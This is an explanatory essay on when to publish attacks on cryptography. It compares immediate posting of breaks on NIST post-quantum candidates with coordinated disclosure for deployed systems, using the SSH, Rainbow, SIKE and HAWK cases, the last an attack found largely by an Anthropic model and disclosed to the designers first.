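# When to publish an attack on cryptography: proposed schemes, deployed systems and the comparison with AI safety

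## Two customs for making an attack public

Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping messages secret, detecting tampering and proving who sent what. Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks on those methods. Much of it is done openly, by researchers at universities and companies who publish what they find. When a researcher breaks a method that someone has only proposed, the custom is to publish the whole attack online immediately. When people already rely on the method, the researcher usually warns whoever can repair it, then waits some weeks or months before publishing. Both customs rest on habit and argument more than on law.

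### What there is to break

An attack can target a primitive, a scheme, a protocol or an implementation. A primitive is a basic mathematical building block, such as a block cipher, which scrambles a fixed-size chunk of data under a secret key. A scheme is a fully specified method, such as a particular cipher or signature method. The two terms overlap, since AES, a widely used block cipher, is a scheme with a published specification and also a primitive in the systems engineers build from it. A protocol, such as the TLS protocol that secures web pages, is a set of rules for exchanging messages using these parts. An implementation is the code or chip that carries out any of these.

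The level of the flaw determines who has to act. One company can patch a mistake in its own code, but a flaw in a protocol's rules affects every product that follows them, and a broken scheme may need replacing everywhere.

A break is an attack showing that a scheme falls short of the security claimed for it, whether or not anyone could carry out the attack. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new schemes in 2016, it required that attacking one take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key by search, which it put at about 2^143 elementary logic operations on an ordinary computer. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts a scheme as broken once a public attack on its smallest proposed version is known to need less computation than that. An attack needing 2^100 operations would therefore be a break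 by a huge margin, yet a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need some 40,000 years to finish it.

Cryptographers take such attacks seriously because later ones tend to need fewer resources. *Analysing Cryptography in the Wild*, Albrecht and Paterson's 2024 retrospective on two decades of attacking systems in use, gives the example of MEGA, an encrypted cloud storage service. The first attack could recover a user's private key after the user had logged in 512 times. MEGA answered that, according to its logs, no user had logged in that often. Within a couple of months a second team reduced the number of logins to six, and a few months after that a third analysis reduced it to two.

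### How a candidate comes to be trusted

Mathematical proofs of security hold only under stated assumptions and a simplified model of the attacker, so much of the confidence in a scheme comes from failed attempts to break it. Designers publish everything except the keys, other cryptographers attack the design, and a standards body picks from the designs that survive.

NIST runs the best-known processes of this sort. It chose AES and the hash function SHA-3 through public competitions, then turned to schemes meant to resist quantum computers. NIST's *Call for Proposals* set a deadline of 30 November 2017, promised several rounds of evaluation over three to five years, and invited outsiders to publish their own analyses. NIST said the process should not be treated as a competition, because it might be impossible to show that one candidate was better than another. Many cryptographers, including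 Bernstein, still call it a competition.

Much of the discussion takes place on two public channels. One is NIST's PQC Forum, a mailing list open to anyone who subscribes (*Email List (PQC Forum)*). The other is the Cryptology ePrint Archive, an online collection of papers that editors check for scope and a few minimal criteria but do not referee. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's main scholarly body, runs the archive and encourages authors to post every submission there "as soon as practically possible" (IACR, 2014).

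NIST received 82 submissions and admitted 69 to the first round (Regenscheid, 2025, *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes*). By the end of 2017, a month after the deadline, cryptanalysts had attacked eight of the 69, some within days (Bernstein and Lange, 2020, *Crypto horror stories*). Cryptanalysts had broken 20 by January 2019, when NIST picked 26 candidates for the second round.

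Surviving the early rounds was weaker evidence of security than one might hope. NIST's 2022 bulletin, *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, named the first four winners and listed four other candidates for further study. One of those four, SIKE, was broken a few weeks later. In a post announcing the results of the 2023 paper, Bernstein (2023) reported that 48% of the original 69 schemes had been broken by then. The share was 25% among schemes that nobody had broken during the first round and 36% among those that NIST picked for the second, so NIST's selection did worse than discarding only the schemes already broken. These figures cover the smallest versions of the schemes as first submitted, and designers have since repaired or enlarged some of them.

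A process like this depends on researchers publishing breaks early. Until a break is public, NIST may promote the scheme, engineers may start building with it, and other cryptanalysts may spend months on a design that is already broken. Keeping the break secret would protect no one, because a scheme that is only a candidate has no users. This argument for open posting weakens once somebody ships a candidate in a product before the review ends.

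### Systems in use: the old quarrel and the compromise

Publishing an attack on a deployed system informs defenders and criminals at the same time. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the two sides of a long dispute over whether to publish. Supporters of "No Disclosure" hold that publishing a flaw gives attackers an instruction manual. The "Full Disclosure" movement answers that people can protect themselves only against dangers they know about, and that publicity gives companies a reason to fix their products.

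*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, by Koch, Hartung and colleagues, describes the weakness of each position. A company can ignore a private report that nobody will ever publish, leaving the flaw for someone else to find. Immediate publication forces the company to act but leaves its users open to attack until a fix arrives.

The compromise is coordinated disclosure, formerly called "responsible disclosure", which now has an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147:2018. The researcher first makes sure that the attack works reliably and writes down how to reproduce it. The researcher then works out who can fix the flaw, which may be the product's developer, the supplier of a component or the platform that distributes the product. Sometimes a government agency also needs to know. The researcher sends a private report with a publication date, and both sides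 keep the attack secret until then, a period called an embargo. The vendor writes a fix, often with the researcher checking it, and gets it to users. Both sides publish on the agreed date, and the researcher publishes then even if there is no fix.

Koch and colleagues call this accepted standard practice in security research and effectively a requirement for getting a paper published. Their own counts support a slightly weaker claim. Most of the calls for papers they read, from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2026, set no specific disclosure requirement, and 16 of the 23 security papers they sampled reported a disclosure. The sample is small, but it is consistent with a custom that most researchers follow even though few conferences state it explicitly.

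### Ninety days, and soon fewer

The usual deadline is 90 days. Its best-known user is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish flaws for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019). Meanwhile, evidence was growing that attackers found or bought many of the same flaws. Vendors moved faster once they had deadlines, and by July 2025 they had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time. The team had extended a deadline in only ten cases, allowing at most 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

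Project Zero argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little harm, because each is usually only one part of a chain of exploits, and an attacker who could build the rest could manage without the report. This argument applies only partly to cryptography, because cryptographic attacks often exploit design flaws or logic errors, which Project Zero lists among the disclosed bugs that are easy for attackers to use.

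In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces early that a flaw exists. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The trial is aimed at a delay that users never see (Willis, 2025). For example, a chip maker may finish a fix that phone makers are slow to build into their own updates. After an early public notice, the phone makers know to start asking for the fix. The team was still maintaining the list, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* (2025), in November 2026. Six reports were then past their deadlines without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

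Willis considers the notices harmless because everyone assumes that complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing of one more. But with a well-studied cipher, just knowing that an attack exists may be the most useful hint an attacker could get.

Project Zero changed its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026. Since 2021 it had allowed 90 days for a fix and, if the fix came in time, another 30 for users to install it before the details came out. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaced this with a single fixed period that runs from the day of the report, whether or not a fix exists. The period is 90 days now and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich's reasons all concern AI. Language models make it more likely that several parties, some of them hostile, will find the same flaw. They also let attackers work backwards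 from a patch to the flaw almost immediately, so withholding the details after a patch gives a false sense of secrecy. And they have raised the number of flaws the team finds, in some targets from a few a year to several a week, which leaves no time to negotiate over each. The period shortens in steps because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline.

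The AI company Anthropic, whose models also find flaws in large numbers, followed three days later. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a published specification. Many cryptographic flaws require such a change.

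### Advice from two people who do this

Albrecht and Paterson give more pointed advice than most policies. They argue that researchers have no particular obligation to the vendor, with whom they normally have no contract or other tie, and that any obligation they do have is to the people who rely on the product, some of whom have no choice. This usually still means cooperating with the vendor, because users need the fix, but it may also mean telling users to stop using the product. Researchers broke the protocol of Bridgefy, a messaging app that media reports linked to protest movements, and broke it again after it was repaired, within two years. A warning may protect users of such a product better than another patch from an inexperienced team.

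They conclude from this that the researchers should keep complete control of the publication date. They have extended the deadline from 90 days to 120, but no further. They have also noticed that vendors start to play down a flaw as publication approaches and executives take over the discussion from engineers, while researchers have their own motive to play it up. They think 90 days is unrealistic from the start for hardware flaws, since that deadline suits software whose maker has a working system for sending out updates.

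Their last piece of advice is to avoid intermediaries, and it comes from an attack on SSH that they published in 2009 with Gaven Watson. SSH is the protocol with which administrators log in to distant computers, and most servers ran an implementation called OpenSSH. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, exploited the way the protocol handled the length of a message. SSH cut each message into blocks and normally encrypted them in a chained mode known as CBC, where each plaintext block p_i is combined with the previous ciphertext block before encryption. Decryption reverses this:

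p_i = c_(i−1) ⊕ D(c_i)

Here c_i is the i-th ciphertext block, D is decryption under the secret key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The first 32 bits of every message held its length and were encrypted with the rest, so the server had to decrypt and use that number before it could check the message for tampering.

The attacker records a block c_i from someone's connection and sends it again as the start of a new message, just after ciphertext block c_n. The server decrypts it to p′ = c_n ⊕ D(c_i), reads the first 32 bits of p′ as a length, and waits for that much data. The attacker sends junk until the tampering check fails and the server drops the connection. The amount of junk reveals the length, which gives the attacker the first 32 bits of p′. The secret text is p_i = p′ ⊕ c_n ⊕ c_(i−1), and the attacker has seen both ciphertext blocks, so they can compute the first 32 bits of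 p_i.

OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths early, which cut the attack's odds of success to about one in 262,000. A variant that recovered 14 bits worked about once in 16,000 tries, and every failure broke the connection. The flaw was in the protocol rather than the cipher, and the implementation only changed the odds. An earlier security proof for a close variant of SSH had missed the flaw because its model left out the length field's role in decryption.

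The three reported the attack through the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a British government body. Eleven vendors had been notified by 7 November 2008, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSH CBC vulnerability* (2008). A week later, CPNI published its advisory, *Plaintext Recovery Attack Against SSH* (2008). It gave the odds of success, noted that the attack depended on how SSH handled certain errors, and recommended switching from CBC to another mode, but left out how the attack worked. To the journalist Jake Edge, this looked like partial disclosure. In *SSH plaintext recovery vulnerability* (2008), he thought the advisory might point a determined attacker in the right direction, though the workaround was a good reason to announce something.

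OpenSSH's developers, who had to write the fix, knew little more. In *OpenSSH security advisory*, Miller (2008) wrote on 21 November that the team could not properly assess the attack because of "CPNI's unwillingness to share necessary information". Working from CPNI's text and a slightly fuller description passed on by CERT, the team guessed that the flaw resembled a weakness known since 2002. In its revised advisory, OpenSSH estimated that an attacker would need about 11,356 broken connections to be likely to succeed, and saw no need for an emergency release. Its first patch, which Red Hat's *CVE-2008-5161 OpenSSH* (2008) recorded on 24 November, made two error messages look alike. This stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. OpenSSH did not make the safer modes the default until version 5.2, which was out by late February 2009.

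A full report might not have changed that order of events, since the team also judged the risk low. Edge found no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaw. But for at least a week the public knew that SSH had a weakness and roughly where it was, while the maintainers of its main implementation could not tell how serious it was. Not everyone draws Albrecht and Paterson's conclusion. Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator when a maintainer doesn't reply, and some flaws, such as KRACK in Wi-Fi encryption, affect more vendors than a few academics can easily contact. An intermediary does less damage when it passes on the full report.

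### Three questions

The reasoning behind both customs comes down to three questions, and they are the ones to put to each of the cases that follow.

Publishing an attack on a candidate scheme normally exposes nobody today, so there is little reason to wait. For a deployed system, it matters how many people use it and what they protect with it. Past messages can also be exposed, because an attacker may record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. This is why NIST wanted to replace vulnerable schemes long before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

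An embargo gives a vendor time to fix a flaw. If the vendor can ship an update in a month, keeping the flaw secret for that month can benefit users. If the flaw is in chips already sold, or the vendor refuses to act, secrecy mostly keeps users from protecting themselves in other ways, such as switching off a feature or changing products. Project Zero publishes at once when a vendor says it will not fix a flaw.

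Secrecy protects users only while nobody hostile has the same attack. Silvanovich adds that a severe flaw is no harder to discover than a trivial one, so severity alone is a poor reason for a longer embargo. A patch can also reveal the flaw. Project Zero treats a public change to source code as roughly equivalent to publication, and Albrecht and Paterson complain of vendors who start repairing a flaw in public while the embargo still runs.

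The answers can conflict. A flaw in a protocol's specification takes longer to repair than a bug in one program, because many parties have to agree on the change and then adopt it, but nothing about the flaw makes rivals slower to find it. Anthropic's exception for such flaws gives vendors the extra time but leaves users exposed for longer to anyone who finds the attack independently.

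## The 2022 breaks of SIKE and Rainbow, posted at once

Researchers broke Rainbow, a signature scheme, in February 2022 and SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, in July. Both schemes had survived years of review by NIST. The researchers posted each full attack online with working code. NIST had not standardised either scheme, so by custom there was no reason to delay publication, but both already had some users.

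### Rainbow

Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed Rainbow in 2005, and by early 2022 it was one of NIST's three finalist signature schemes. A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic polynomials in many variables over a small finite field (in the smallest version, a number system with 16 elements). To sign a message, the signer converts it to a list of target values and finds an input for which the polynomials give those values. Anyone can check the signature by evaluating the polynomials. Finding such an input is hard for random polynomials, but the signer has built these around a secret structure that makes it easy.

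Write P for the whole list. The smallest second-round version has 64 polynomials in 96 variables. Its secret includes a 32-dimensional space O of inputs on which every polynomial equals zero, and a 32-dimensional space W of outputs. For any input x and any o in O, the difference

D_x(o) = P(x + o) − P(x) − P(o)

lies in W.

Beullens's attack in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* starts by picking x at random. D_x is then a linear function, and on the secret space it behaves like a random 32-by-32 matrix. About one such matrix in 15 sends some non-zero vector to zero. In those cases, there is a secret vector o with both D_x(o) = 0 and P(o) = 0, and the attacker can solve for it. The condition D_x(o) = 0 gives 64 linear equations, which leave 32 of the 96 unknowns free. A shortcut reduces the problem to 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns. Because there are about twice as many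 equations as unknowns, a known algorithm can either find the solution or show that there is none, in which case the attacker guesses again. One secret vector is enough to remove the outer layer of the key, leaving a small key for Oil and Vinegar, the older scheme Rainbow builds on. An attack from 1998 quickly breaks a key of that size.

Each guess took 3 hours and 32 minutes on an eight-core laptop, so the whole attack takes 53 hours on average. Beullens separately checked the odds of a good guess by testing 4,000 guesses against a known secret key. He found 242 good guesses where about 266 were expected, a difference that could be due to chance.

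The table gives the estimated work required, in elementary logic operations. Levels 1, 3 and 5 are NIST's labels for schemes meant to be as hard to break as AES with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

| Rainbow version | Level | Best earlier attack | Best attack in Beullens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round | 1 | 2^123 | 2^61 |
| Second round | 3 | 2^151 | 2^131 |
| Second round | 5 | 2^191 | 2^164 |
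| Third round | 1 | 2^127 | 2^69 |
| Third round | 3 | 2^177 | 2^157 |
| Third round | 5 | 2^226 | 2^206 |

Breaking the third-round level 1 version takes about 2^8 times as much work as breaking the one Beullens attacked, or roughly a year and a half on the same laptop. Beullens thought an attacker with moderate resources could do it. The larger versions were in no practical danger, so the designers could have kept Rainbow viable by using the level 3 version for level 1. But its signatures are 2.5 times as large as those of the level 1 version, and its public keys are 4.4 times as large. Beullens argued that an enlarged Rainbow would be less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, an older and simpler scheme that the new attacks do not seem to affect.

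The Rainbow team seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In June, team member Bo-Yin Yang cited the attack and proposed parameters for Oil and Vinegar instead (Yang 2022, in *UOV parameters*). In July, NIST chose the other two finalists as standards and announced a new call for signature schemes, naming Oil and Vinegar as an example of what it wanted.

Beullens had shown the Rainbow team earlier attacks before announcing them. In October 2020, Beullens (2020), in *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, announced two weaker attacks and thanked the team for reviewing a draft. The better attack made Rainbow's three versions 2^20, 2^40 and 2^55 times easier to break. The team publicly confirmed the attacks about four hours later, and subsequently argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements. The Rainbow Team's *Modified Parameters of Rainbow in Response to a Refined Analysis* (2020) records that NIST's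 analysts had also told the team about a sharper analysis of an older attack, and that the team changed its parameters. Beullens's 2022 paper mentions no review by the team. It appeared on 24 February, according to *Explaining the Rainbow Attack* (2022), a blog post from the following day.

### SIKE

SIKE was a version of SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIDH uses a huge network of elliptic curves linked by maps called isogenies. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 6x² + x, with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. An isogeny maps one curve to another and preserves this addition. The network has about p/12 curves, where p is a prime (Robert, *Breaking SIDH*, 2022), and p has 434 bits in SIKE's smallest recommended version.

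Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Alice takes a secret walk of *a* steps along isogenies of degree 2, and Bob takes a secret walk of *b* steps along isogenies of degree 3. Each publishes the curve at the end of their walk. To reach a shared secret, each must repeat their own walk from the other's endpoint. To do this, Alice needs to know where Bob's walk sends two particular points of the starting curve, so Bob also publishes the images of those points, and Alice does the same for Bob.

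Finding a path between two curves in the network is still a hard problem. SIKE's weakness was in the extra points. An earlier team, which included Chloe Martindale, had attacked versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters, according to slides by Castryck and Decru (2023), but that attack did not break SIKE's parameters.

In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru combined the published points with a 1997 theorem by Kani. The attacker guesses the first few steps of Bob's walk, for which there are only a few possibilities. The attacker then uses the guess and the published points to construct a second walk, which starts at a pair of elliptic curves and passes through two-dimensional relatives of these curves. By Kani's theorem, this walk ends at another pair of curves if the guess is right. After a wrong guess it almost never does, because pairs make up only about 10/p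 of the places where it could end. The attacker keeps the guess that passes this test and repeats the process for the next few steps, which recovers Bob's walk without a search through all possible walks.

The test also requires an auxiliary isogeny of degree c = 2^a − 3^b out of the starting curve. SIKE's starting curve made one easy to construct, because it has an unusual map to itself, written 2i, which multiplies points by −4 when applied twice. If c = u² + 4v² for whole numbers u and v, then the map u + v·2i has degree c. The attacker can adjust a and b slightly until such u and v exist.

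The table compares single-core running times from July 2022 with those in the revised paper, after improvements to Magma, the algebra software that ran the code. The first two rows are deliberately weakened versions that Microsoft had published as challenges for attackers.

| Version | July 2022 | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| $IKEp182 (challenge) | about 4 min | 55 s |
| $IKEp217 (challenge) | about 6 min | 85 s |
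| SIKEp434 (level 1) | 62 min | 10 min |
| SIKEp503 (level 2) | 2 h 19 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 (level 3) | 8 h 15 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 (level 5) | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

Larger keys could not have made SIKE secure, as they might have done for Rainbow, because the attack broke even the largest version in less than a day. Later work by Decru and Kunzweiler, which Bernstein cites, cut the time for that version to 11 seconds.

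Castryck and Decru posted their paper on Saturday 30 July, 25 days after NIST moved SIKE to its fourth round. That evening a user shared the news on NIST's mailing list (Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). Jao replied 14 minutes later that the result was legitimate and very impressive. Jao had already seen the paper and had kept quiet so that Castryck and Decru could announce it, but nothing in the exchange suggests that the designers were warned before it went online.

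Jao also said that a possible repair was to generate a random starting curve with no known special maps, but was careful not to promise much for it, since "attacks always get better, never worse".

### The repair lasted eleven days

Other researchers could start work at once. By 1 August, Andrew Sutherland had prepared a live demonstration that solved the larger, $50,000 challenge in under five minutes (Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*). By 8 August, outsiders had rewritten the attack for SageMath, a free alternative to Magma (Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*).

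On 9 August, Maino and Martindale (2022) announced an attack that needed no special knowledge of the starting curve. It was slower than Castryck and Decru's, and its running time was not polynomial in the key size, but they expected an ordinary computer to solve the $50,000 challenge with it. The next day the cryptographer Chris Peikert told the mailing list about a new two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired SIKE in polynomial time. The description fits Damien Robert's result, which Castryck and Decru call the most remarkable of the follow-ups. Robert moved the construction from two dimensions to eight. This let him build the auxiliary map from any starting curve, because every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, whereas only some have the form u² + 4v².

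Maino and Martindale's follow-up attack applies to any scheme that publishes the images of points under a secret isogeny, such as B-SIDH and Séta. It does not apply to CSIDH or SQIsign, which publish no such points. The SIKE team warned on its website that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and that nobody should use them.

On 11 August NIST's Dustin Moody replied to a question on the list that NIST had no plans to invite new key-exchange schemes, because it expected the remaining fourth-round candidates to provide an alternative to lattices, the mathematics behind its first choice. Jacob Alperin-Sheriff asked whether that still held now that "the one markedly different scheme is totally broken".

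A 90-day embargo from 30 July would have run until 28 October. By then the designers might well have adopted the random starting curve in private, and NIST could have received the attack and a broken repair on the same day. This is a guess, but SIDH's co-inventor could not tell on the first day whether the repair would hold, and people outside both teams showed that it did not. The designers could have told more experts in confidence, but they would have had to know that Robert was the person to ask.

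The attack might not have stayed secret until October anyway. Just before posting it, Castryck and Decru learned that Maino and Martindale had started pursuing related ideas.

### Candidates that already had users

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had put SIKE into live services while NIST was still reviewing it. It had earlier added the second-round version for connections to its Key Management Service, which holds customers' encryption keys (AWS). On 16 March 2022 it announced that this service and its certificate service now supported third-round SIKE, BIKE and Kyber in all public regions (AWS (2022)). Any AWS customer who switched SIKE on was therefore using it in a working security system.

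AWS used SIKE only in a hybrid with an older elliptic-curve key exchange. The two computers in a connection run both exchanges and derive the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. An internet draft for such connections, *draft-campagna-tls-bike-sike-hybrid*, states the aim as a connection at least as secure as the older method against ordinary computers and at least as secure as the new one against quantum computers. After 30 July an attacker could recover the SIKE result but still had to break the elliptic-curve exchange, so AWS customers lost only the extra protection against a future quantum computer.

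AWS therefore did not have to treat the break as an emergency. By 25 January 2023 it had restricted these services to Kyber, according to a note on AWS's *How to tune TLS for hybrid post-quantum cryptography with Kyber*. The overhead of a hybrid can be small. In AWS's measurements, adding Kyber took about a quarter of a millisecond of computing on each side and added 2,356 bytes when a connection opened. AWS later moved to ML-KEM, the standard that NIST developed from Kyber, and kept the older exchange alongside it (AWS).

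The xx messenger, an app designed to resist quantum computers, also used SIDH. Its developers at xx network published an advisory, *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx*, on the day of the break. They thanked Castryck and Decru for publishing but added, "we wish you had not posted this attack on a Saturday morning". They had paired SIDH with a conventional 3072-bit Diffie–Hellman key exchange because they regarded new quantum-resistant schemes as experimental, so messages remained safe from existing computers. They later replaced SIDH with CTIDH, a relative of CSIDH.

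The remaining harm was to recorded messages. Anyone who had stored traffic from AWS or the xx messenger could read it if they ever got a large enough quantum computer. An embargo could not have undone this, and no attacker had such a machine, so there was no one to keep the break secret from. An embargo would have made the harm slightly worse, because users would have spent another three months sending messages they wrongly thought were safe from quantum computers.

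Under an embargo, some users would also have learned of the break before others. Amazon had people on the SIKE team (Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE*), so it would have heard early. The xx developers had picked up a published design, as anyone can with a candidate, and nobody keeps a list of such users to warn.

Rainbow had fewer known users. SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* identifies both a cryptocurrency and an implementation of PQ-WireGuard, a quantum-resistant variant of a protocol for private networks. The cryptocurrency is the harder case because anyone who can forge an owner's signature can spend the owner's coins, and the attack needed no quantum computer. If the currency accepted a Rainbow signature alone, no second scheme protected its holders, and a few weeks' private warning might have let them move their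 money. The attack was practical only against the smallest versions of Rainbow, so the danger depended on which version the currency used.

Moody drew a stricter lesson from the Rainbow attack, calling it in a March 2022 talk an argument "to not put candidates into products until the standard is done", as Bernstein (2022) reported. Bernstein objected that waiting would leave today's internet users unprotected against future quantum computers. For key exchange, the experience of AWS and the xx messenger supports Bernstein. Both used a candidate early alongside an older method, and when the candidate failed completely, the older method still protected their users against every existing computer. Moody's advice makes more sense for products that would rely on the candidate alone.

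### How often candidates break

SIKE and Rainbow had got unusually far before they broke, but many other candidates broke too. Bernstein counts 33 of NIST's original 69 schemes as broken, 20 by demonstrated attacks and 13 on the basis of estimates. NIST had kept 10 of the 12 schemes that fell only after the first round, but just 18 of the 36 that nobody had broken. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes over secure ones, or that the schemes it picked attracted more attackers. If the second explanation is right, some of the schemes NIST dropped may be just as weak, and nobody has looked hard enough to find out.

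Schemes failed so often that a rule delaying the publication of every break would have kept much of the review secret. Bernstein lists 21 schemes as broken in the first round, which lasted about 14 months (another passage in the same paper gives 20 schemes). If researchers had withheld each break for 90 days, four or five candidates would have had unpublished breaks on an average day.

The delays would also have added up, because attacks build on one another. An algorithm by Bardet and colleagues broke four of the 69 schemes at once and made an older attack on Rainbow much more efficient. Beullens then used that algorithm in the attacks on Rainbow's larger versions. If Bardet's team had kept the algorithm secret while the designers of those four schemes worked on repairs, Beullens would have had to wait for it or reinvent it.

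These drawbacks come from keeping an attack private for a long time. Showing the designers a draft, as Beullens did in 2020 and Anthropic did with HAWK in 2026, can catch mistakes without withholding the attack from everyone else for three months. A longer private warning may be justified when someone already relies on a candidate with no other scheme to protect them if it breaks, as the Rainbow cryptocurrency may have done. That depends on who is using the scheme, so it can't be decided from NIST's label of "candidate" alone.

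## HAWK, a candidate whose designers were told first

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic found an attack on HAWK, another signature scheme under review at NIST. Most of the mathematics came from the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK was only a candidate, and nobody has reported a product that relied on it, so under the field's usual practice Anthropic could have published the attack at once. Instead, it told the designers in June and published on 28 July.

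### A grid with a hidden symmetry

HAWK's designers submitted it to NIST's new call for signature schemes in 2023. By May 2026 NIST had cut the field from 40 schemes to nine, and HAWK was the only one left that used lattices, according to the Hawk team. HAWK was attractive because its signatures were small and it needed only whole-number arithmetic, which suits cheap chips. A signature in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, took 555 bytes.

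A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. You can describe a lattice by listing steps that can be combined to reach every point. In two dimensions, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) work, and so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). HAWK's secret key is a less tidy list of steps, like the second pair. The public key gives the lengths of these steps and the angles between them, but not the steps themselves.

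In the small example, the public key would give the steps' squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3, which records the angle between them. An attacker can look for combinations of the steps with squared length 1. The first step minus the second works, since 5 − 2·3 + 2 = 1. So does twice the second minus the first, since 4·2 − 4·3 + 5 = 1. These two combinations are at right angles, so the attacker has found the square grid and can compute a working key from it. In HAWK-512 the grid has 1,024 dimensions, and the running time of every known method for this search grows exponentially with the dimension.

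The designers built the steps from polynomials to keep keys small. Four polynomials with 512 coefficients each replace a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. This structure has symmetries that an ordinary list of steps lacks. One of them, written τ, changes X to −X, which turns 1 + 2X + 3X² into 1 − 2X + 3X².

In *HAWK*, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already studied symmetries called automorphisms, which rearrange a grid but leave all distances unchanged. They showed that anyone who found an automorphism for a HAWK public key, beyond the few already known, could recover the secret key by working in half as many dimensions. They knew of no way to find such an automorphism, and wrote that HAWK's security was unaffected.

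Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, supplied the missing symmetry. Write B for the secret key and τ(B) for the same key after the change of signs. The attack looks for

V = B⁻¹ τ(B),

which records how the change of signs alters the key. The attacker knows neither B nor τ(B), but V satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest points. HAWK-512 has 514 of these shortest points. The attacker finds them and picks out V and −V by checking which coefficients are odd and which are even. V gives an automorphism, and the points that it leaves in place form another square grid, this time in 512 dimensions. Finding the tidy steps of that grid, as in the small example, yields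 a key that signs as well as the original.

The search uses an algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, that halves the dimension again. Claude wrote an explanation, *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which the cryptographer Matthew Green posted with a warning that it might contain errors. It points out that the structure that made HAWK compact also contained the symmetry. The attack does not make the general lattice problem any easier, and it does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST had chosen to standardise.

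### Sixty hours, and what they took off the price

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to exploit it. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

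The price is low for a scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review, but the model built on work that had nearly broken it. Van Gent thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction.

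The table shows the size of the searches and the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key.

| Version | Purpose | Search dimension | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | challenge | 211 → 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | level 1 | 452 → 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | level 5 | 940 → 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic's figures for HAWK-256 give a saving of 2^26, or about 67 million times. The paper estimates the work for one search in dimension d as 2^(0.292d), which gives 2^62 before and 2^38 after, a slightly smaller saving of about 17 million times. The 2^64 probably comes from the designers' description of HAWK-256 as having "around 64 bits" of security. The other two rows use a more detailed model of the work, so they can't be compared directly with the first.

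The new estimate for HAWK-512, 2^108 operations, is an upper bound that Straznickas and Weis derive from a proof. The less cautious method that HAWK's own designers used gives about 2^81. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need ten million years for 2^108 operations but only about four weeks for 2^81. Neither figure accounts for memory, which these searches need in enormous amounts. Anthropic is right that HAWK-512 remains impractical to attack, but the security margin may be much smaller than 2^108 suggests.

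HAWK-512 now fell far short of the 2^143 that NIST requires at level 1. The designers could have offered HAWK-1024 instead, but its public key and signature together take 3,661 bytes, against 1,579 for HAWK-512. According to the security vendor Qtonic Quantum (2026), a participant on NIST's mailing list noted that the larger total is about the same as for ML-DSA-44, a lattice scheme that NIST has already standardised. The Hawk team concluded that doubling the parameters, or the other obvious repair it considered, would make the scheme uncompetitive.

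### A target made for attackers

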